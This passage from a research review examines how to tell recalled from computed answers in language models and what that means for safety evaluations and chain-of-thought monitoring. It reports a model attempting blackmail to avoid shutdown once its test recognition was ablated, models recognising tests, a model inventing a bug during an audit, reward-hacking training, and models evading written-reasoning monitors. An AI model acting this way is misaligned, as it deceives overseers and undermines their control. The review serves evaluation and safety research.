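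*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested whether one direction is enough and whether it survives further training. Nabi used the small model Qwen3-0.6B and 400 questions, half from mathematics sets and half from trivia sets, with similar length distributions. One direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 99.75%. A classifier using all 1,024 dimensions did no better, so Nabi agrees with Hong and colleagues that one direction can be enough.

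However, a classifier that only counted words in the questions, without using the model, reached 96% accuracy. An earlier version of the test did not match the groups for length, and the number of tokens alone gave 96.5% accuracy. The direction also separated the groups almost perfectly from the first layers, before the model could have done much reasoning. These results suggest that most of the separation comes from vocabulary and subject matter. Nabi therefore describes the direction as separating two groups of tasks and does not claim that it causes reasoning.

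Nabi then compared the model with a publicly available version that had been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. In the new version, a direction again separated the groups with an AUROC of 1.00, but its cosine similarity with the original direction averaged 0.45, where 1 would mean no change, and was as low as 0.17 in a middle layer. The two directions are still related, since random directions in 1,024 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.03.

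Researchers who use such a direction to monitor a model should therefore re-estimate it after further training, although the new estimate will still depend on the same weak labels. The two studies are compatible, because Hong and colleagues did not claim that the direction survives further training. Neither study shows that the direction separates recalled answers from reasoned ones when the question is the same.

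### Two copies of one model

Testing a recall detector properly requires answers whose history the researchers know. Hong and colleagues mention a definition of memorisation that would help, based on how a model's answer changes when similar examples are missing from its training data. They leave open whether their direction tracks memorisation in this sense. A direct test would put the same question to two copies of a model, only one of which had trained on the answer:

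1. Write new questions that the model can usually answer by working them out, such as calculations with random numbers. Divide them at random into sets A and B.
2. Make two copies of the model. Train the first on the questions and answers in set A and the second on those in set B, with the same ordinary text mixed in and the same number of training steps.
3. Ask both copies every question and apply the detector to each.
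4. Count how often the detector gives the higher recall score to the copy that trained on that question.

Guessing would give 50%. A detector that responds only to the prompt would do no better, because both copies receive identical text. Prompt length and vocabulary therefore cannot explain a higher score. Including only questions that both copies answer correctly also rules out the answer's frequency and format as explanations. A RADAR-style classifier that labelled every question as reasoning would match the prompts' labels but score only 50% on this test.

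Both copies need training because training can change a trajectory. When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on their family puzzles, the family words became readable much earlier, even for puzzles the models had not seen. When they used a lighter method that adjusted only the attention weights, the timing stayed about the same. If researchers compared a fine-tuned copy with the original model, a detector could succeed just by recognising which one had been fine-tuned. Training both copies lets each serve as the control for the other. Researchers should also use the same lens for both, so that they don't mistake a difference between lenses for a difference between models.

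Researchers need to control for confidence separately. If the copy that trained on an answer gives it a probability of 99% and the other copy gives it 70%, a detector could identify the trained copy from the output alone. Researchers could compare only pairs with similar final probabilities, or check whether the detector does better than the final probability alone. The results on prompt injection and true statements suggest that a single-layer classifier should be another baseline.

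Training on an answer also doesn't guarantee that the model recalls it. The first copy may have learned the answer to 347 + 158 and still calculate it each time. For clearer cases, researchers could replace some training answers with wrong ones, as Du and colleagues did. A copy that gives the exact wrong answer it was trained on has almost certainly memorised it. But these cases may not represent ordinary contamination, because the model has to override a sum it can calculate, whereas a correct memorised answer agrees with the calculation.

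The number of repetitions could also matter a lot. A model that has seen an answer a hundred times may show a clear pattern that is missing after one exposure, so researchers should test both. They should also apply the detector, without adjusting it, to a different model and different kinds of questions. In practice, someone investigating a benchmark has no clean version of the model for comparison.

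## Use in safety evaluations

Safety evaluators rarely have a clean copy for comparison either. They test models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer system. They also stage situations to see how models behave.

The results of safety evaluations are open to three doubts. A high score may reflect memorised answers or a skill that extends to new problems. The model may have reached its answer in its written reasoning or had it beforehand. It may also have behaved well in a staged situation because it recognised the test.

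### Stored answers and hazardous skill

Both memorised and worked-out answers can matter in a dangerous-capability test. If a model recites a correct step of a hazardous procedure from memory, the user still has that step. The distinction affects what we can infer from the score about questions outside the test. Recall is limited to what the training data contained, whereas a model that can work out why a procedure failed can also help with failures that nobody has written about.

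A model may have memorised from a test's answer key that the answer to question 212 is C, without learning anything about the subject. This is harmless, but it raises the score as much as real knowledge does. Evidence that a model recalled an answer therefore doesn't show whether the score overstates the danger. Asking the question again without the options would help, because a model that has memorised only the letter should fail.

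Evaluators can measure how much of a score comes from memory more easily in school mathematics than in hazardous subjects, because they can change a number in a problem and calculate the new answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, did this with three DeepSeek models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. In several languages, including English, French and Chinese, the models gave the right answer about 20% of the time without writing any reasoning.

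Those answers could have come from memory or from a quick internal calculation. Liu and colleagues applied the logit lens, and the right answer moved through the ranking in much the same way in every language, although accuracy differed greatly between languages. To separate memory from calculation, they turned to the questions. They took the problems that a model had solved without reasoning at least once in ten attempts, and made two kinds of change. In one, they altered a single number so that the answer should change. In the other, they reworded the problem and kept its meaning. The results for English were as follows:

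| Model size | Old answer returned after the number change, without / with reasoning | Right answer after rewording, without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% / 25% | 70% / 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% / 16% | 86% / 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% / 20% | 81% / 99% |

A model that still gives the old answer after a number in the problem has changed may well have memorised it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorised some answers but mostly recalculated. They treat the rate of old answers as an upper limit on memorisation, because about 10% of the edited problems still had the same answer. With ten attempts per problem, a model could also reach the old answer by guessing. Guessing might explain why the models gave the old answer more often in Swahili (37% to 52% without reasoning), a language in which they have presumably seen far less mathematics.

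The evidence for recalculation is also incomplete. The number test counts how often the old answer returns, not how often the model finds the new one, so a return rate of 30% doesn't mean that the model calculated the other 70%. The rewording test lacks a baseline. Even with identical wording, a model would fail some problems in a second round of ten attempts after solving them once in the first, so part of the drop from 100% may not be due to the rewording.

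These results suggest contamination in a mathematics benchmark, but they don't show how common it is in tests of hazardous knowledge. Changing the numbers in questions would also be hard to do in those tests, because an evaluator can change a quantity in a calculation but can't change a published fact.

### A detector applied to 500 questions

A detector based on prediction trajectories would not require changing any questions. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the model recalled the answers to 10% of them. Suppose also that the detector correctly classifies 76.7% of the recalled answers and 76.7% of the computed ones, the rate at which RADAR matched its labels on ambiguous prompts.

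| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as recalled | 38 | 105 | 143 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 345 | 357 |
| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Only about 27% of the flagged answers are recalled. The detector is equally accurate on recalled and computed answers, but there are nine times as many computed answers for it to flag by mistake.

An evaluator might still delete the flagged questions and recalculate the score. Suppose the model correctly answered all 50 recalled questions and 250 of the other 450. Its overall score is 60%, but its score on the questions it did not recall is 55.6%. If false alarms are equally likely for right and wrong answers, deleting the flagged questions lowers the overall score to 57.0%, which is closer to 55.6%.

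The false alarms may not be spread evenly between right and wrong answers. Trajectory features seem to track confidence, and confident answers are more often right, so more of the false alarms may be on right answers. In the worst case, all 105 are on right answers, and the recalculated score is 44%. In a dangerous-capability test, a score that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

Estimating the overall share of recalled answers is a more modest goal. If a detector flags a share f of the answers and classifies a share a of both kinds correctly, the estimate is

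$$\hat p = \frac{f-(1-a)}{2a-1}$$

With f at 28.6% and a at 76.7%, this gives the correct 10%. But the estimate is very sensitive to a. An evaluator who took a to be 72% would get 1.5%, while 80% would give 14%. RADAR's 76.7% measures agreement with labels based on the prompts, so evaluators can't rely on it as a value of a that is accurate to within a few points.

The detector would be more useful for deciding which questions to rewrite. Rewriting only the 143 flagged questions would cover 38 of the 50 recalled answers and take less than a third of the work of rewriting them all.

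### Answers that precede the written reasoning

A different kind of test asks how much of its written reasoning a model needs. Researchers cut the text off partway and make the model answer at once. Liu and colleagues did this at regular intervals and combined the results into a score:

$$\mathrm{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\big(1-g(r)\big)\,dr$$

Here r is the fraction of the reasoning the model keeps, a(r) is its accuracy at that point, and g(r) is the share of its correct answers that already appear in the visible text. If a model is right 60% of the time with half of its reasoning, and the text already contains a quarter of those correct answers, that point contributes 0.6 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45. A high score means the model can often answer before writing the answer down.

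For the 32-billion-parameter model in English, the score was 0.53 on the school problems and 0.06 on the much harder problems from the AIME competition. On the AIME problems, the model usually could not answer until it had written out most of its reasoning.

A model can also score low because it writes the answer early and then continues checking. Nemotron-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, scored only 0.11 on the school problems, although its accuracy after truncation was the highest of the models tested. It often wrote the right answer within the first fifth of its steps, so the truncated text usually contained the answer already.

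Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared cutting off the text with reading the model's internal state. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions, and tried to predict the model's final choice from an unfinished chain of thought in three ways:

- They trained a probe on the model's internal activity.
- They interrupted the model and made it choose.
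- They gave the text to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether it indicated an answer.

On MMLU, a broad exam, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the model reading the text identified the answer much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together in DeepSeek-R1. In that model, the probe's accuracy rose faster than the text reader's by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its internal state even on the hard questions.

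Boppana and colleagues call text performative when the model keeps deliberating after it has become confident of its answer. Some of the gap between the probe and the text reader comes from how they set up the reader. They let it reply that there was no answer yet, so that it would not solve the question itself. It would therefore lag behind the probe even when the text contained everything needed to work out the answer. Stopping early is better evidence that the later text was unnecessary. Ending the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

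They also suggest that answers appear early on MMLU because its questions mostly require recall. This may be right, but it relies on the same inference as the timing test, using position in the text instead of layer depth. The DeepSeek models often solved school mathematics problems before writing anything, and usually stopped giving the old answer when a number in the problem changed. A model can therefore have calculated an answer that is available before the text begins.

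An ordinary linear probe, which reads one token at a time, did little better than chance at every layer, whereas the successful probe learned which earlier tokens to combine. A lens also reads one position at a time, so someone who decoded a single token in a long chain of thought could easily miss an answer the model already had.

Decisions about actions can also precede the text. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026) studied whether reasoning models would call an external tool, such as a search engine. A linear probe predicted the decision with high confidence before the model acted, and in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Shifting the model's internal state along the direction associated with the decision reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the decision changed, the written reasoning often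 justified the new choice, so an evaluator who read only that reasoning could miss that the researchers had caused the change.

### Writing as an aid to memory

A model that answers correctly only when it can write out its reasoning may still be recalling a fact rather than computing the answer. In *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. They found that reasoning helped the models recall single facts, such as the year in which a particular chemist entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that they almost never reached without it, even over many attempts.

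Gekhman and Herzig identified two causes. To test whether extra processing was enough, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This filler substantially improved recall compared with no reasoning, much as lists of numbers helped Gemini 3 Pro with multi-hop questions. But it never worked as well as the real reasoning, and adding more of it eventually helped little.

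The other cause was the recall of related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, for example, a model may list the first nine and then recall the tenth. The researchers extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any mention of the answer, and gave the model only the facts that remained. This recovered most of the benefit, even with reasoning switched off.

The method also carries the risk that an invented fact in the reasoning could mislead the model. Answers were much less likely to be correct when the reasoning contained even one invented fact, but this could also be because obscure subjects make both invented facts and wrong answers more likely.

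Switching off written reasoning is a poor way to isolate the hazardous knowledge a model has stored, because the test can understate what the model would reveal in ordinary use.

Writing out reasoning steps can also interfere with a model's recall. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to capitalise book titles. It was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 26.7% when it wrote out its steps. The researchers think the model could recall well-known titles whole, and that writing out steps gave it more chances to make a mistake.

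Their main aim was to find memorised material inside the reasoning itself. For each token, they took the model's 20 most probable candidates and searched its training data to count how often each one followed the same preceding words. The score for this local kind of memorisation is the Spearman correlation between the two:

$$\mathrm{STIM}_{\text{local}} = \rho\big(\{P(x_i)\},\ \{f(w,x_i)\}\big)$$

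P(x_i) is the model's probability for candidate x_i, and f(w, x_i) is the number of times that candidate follows the words w in the training data. Two similar scores measure associations with words in the question and with earlier parts of the answer.

In one example, the model had to count how often "pitanga" occurs in a list of fruits. The word occurred 6 times, but the model wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score was 0.81 and the score for the question was 0.03, which suggests that the model continued a common phrase instead of counting. Across the tasks, local memorisation was the most common source of error, accounting for up to 67% of wrong tokens.

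A high score doesn't prove that the model recalled the token. After "3 + 4 =", the most common continuation in the training data is probably also the correct one, so a model that calculated the sum would get a high score too. A high score is stronger evidence of recall when the answer is wrong, since a familiar phrase may have replaced the right number.

Li and colleagues also changed the questions, for example by using longer numbers, decimals or binary notation. OLMo 2's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. Some of this drop may reflect reliance on familiar patterns, but binary arithmetic and long decimals are also harder for a model that calculates its answers. Replacing a number with another of similar size, as in the multilingual study, is a fairer test of memorization.

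### Reasoning that models leave unwritten

Models can now solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes their written reasoning less useful to evaluators. A typical safeguard is to have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties this safeguard relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

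*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article on these findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved math problems estimated to take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit was about 6 minutes for the models the institute had tested earlier. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models omit things in ordinary use.

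OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the two abilities to different parts of a model's development. Initial training that makes models better at predicting text also improves their reasoning without written steps, as do some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well monitoring works, but expects written reasoning to become less informative as models improve.

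A correct answer with no written steps is weaker evidence of recall than it used to be. Two years ago, an evaluator might reasonably have assumed that a model that solved a hard problem immediately had seen it before, but GPT-6 Astra might have worked out the answer without writing down any steps.

### "Fake" and "fictional"

Some evaluations test how a model behaves rather than what it knows. In one staged situation, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The evaluators want to see whether it will blackmail the executive. If it doesn't, it may have acted on principle, or it may have recognised that it was being tested.

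*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports Jacobian lens readouts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read these emails, before it had written anything. "Leverage" and "scandal" appeared at the messages about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" at the announcement. "Fake" and "fictional" also appeared at early positions in the prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues removed this recognition to find out whether it affected the model's behaviour. They chose words such as "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation" that appeared among the lens's top 20 tokens on six versions of the prompt. They ablated the directions for these words at every token position in the workspace layers, and ran each version 30 times with and without the ablation.

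| | Normal runs | Runs with the words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning states that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the ablation had made no difference and the runs were independent, all 13 attempts would fall in the altered runs by chance only about once in 10,000 times. Recognising the test therefore seems to be one reason the model behaved well. It is not the only reason, because the model still did not attempt blackmail in about 93% of the altered runs, usually arguing that blackmail was wrong regardless of its situation.

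The 7% rate is harder to apply to real use. The comparison is with an unaltered model, so some of the change could come from damage unrelated to recognising tests. Removing an equal number of unrelated words would help to measure that damage. The list also includes general words such as "experiment" and "testing". In addition, a model that cannot represent "fake" differs from one that can but detects nothing fake when it processes a real emergency.

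The readout also doesn't show how Claude recognised the test. Claude might have inferred it from implausible details. But the scenario had appeared in earlier published research, so the model might instead have recalled a description of it from its training data. Rewriting the story with a different company, secret and threat would help to distinguish these explanations. If "fake" then appeared much less often, recall would be the more likely one.

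Even "fake" and "fictional" don't always indicate that a model has recognised a test. When Sonnet 4.5 played a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared at the start of its turn. In an audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. "Fake" appeared as it began to add the bug, and described the model's own conduct. When Opus 4.5 received false search results, "fake" and "injection" appeared because it had correctly identified an attempt to manipulate it. A program that counted these words as test recognition would group all three cases with the blackmail scenario.

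Such readouts are easier to interpret when compared with those of a second model. The researchers compared a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that graded it with a baseline that lacked this training. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the first model's readouts even when the task was to multiply 17 by 23, but never in the baseline's. The logit lens showed neither word in the first model.

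Full sentences could be less ambiguous than single words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model together, one to describe an internal vector in ordinary language and the other to rebuild the vector from that description alone. In the audit of Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention it.

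The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The copy that writes the description is also a capable language model, so, like other flexible decoders, it might add its own conclusions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, including changes to the prompt.

### Access, cost and strength of evidence

Evaluators outside the developer can often only send text to the model and read the text it returns, so they cannot use several of the methods.

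| Method | Access required | Main cost | What a clear result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions | Ordinary interface | Experts to write questions of equal difficulty | The score extends, or fails to extend, to unseen questions |
| Altered questions | Ordinary interface | Checking that each change has the intended effect | The model recalled, or did not recall, a particular answer |
| Training-data search | The training data | Indexing and searching a very large collection of text | The model had an opportunity to memorise the question |
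| Truncated reasoning | Control over the model's written reasoning | Many extra runs | The model can answer without the rest of its text |
| Lens or probe | The model's internal state | Low once someone has fitted the lens | Certain information is readable at a certain point |
| Ablation or swapping | The ability to change the internal state | Repeated runs and control experiments | The answer or behaviour depends on what the researchers changed |

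Fresh questions give the most direct evidence about skill, because a model cannot have memorised questions that did not exist during its training. However, comparing scores on old and fresh questions does not reliably detect small amounts of contamination. In the earlier example, recalled answers raised the score from 55.6% to 60%. With 500 old and 500 fresh questions, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 percentage points, so a gap of 4.4 points could easily be due to chance. An evaluator would need about 1,000 questions of each kind for the gap to reach two standard errors. Altered questions need smaller samples, because each can be compared with its own original.

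Searching the training data can show that it contained a test question, which no lens can show. But a search may miss translated or reworded copies, and few models have training data that is open to search. As far as Li and colleagues knew, only OLMo and Pythia had training data that was both fully open and indexed, and Pythia solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems.

Lenses are becoming easier to obtain. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens that groups similar internal states, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. In their tests, it revealed intermediate values more reliably than the original. They released the code and a set of fitted lenses, which an evaluator of an open model could start with. A lens is useless without access to the model's internal state, so outside evaluators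 of Claude or GPT-6 Astra depend on the developer's cooperation.

Developers have that access and increasingly need it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and argues that this makes the need for monitors that read a model's internal activity more urgent. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

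The base-rate problem is also worse for a monitor that runs on everyday use, since misconduct should be far rarer than recalled test answers. If one conversation in 1,000 contained misconduct, a monitor that correctly classified 99% of conversations with misconduct and 99% of those without it would still raise about ten false alarms for every real case.
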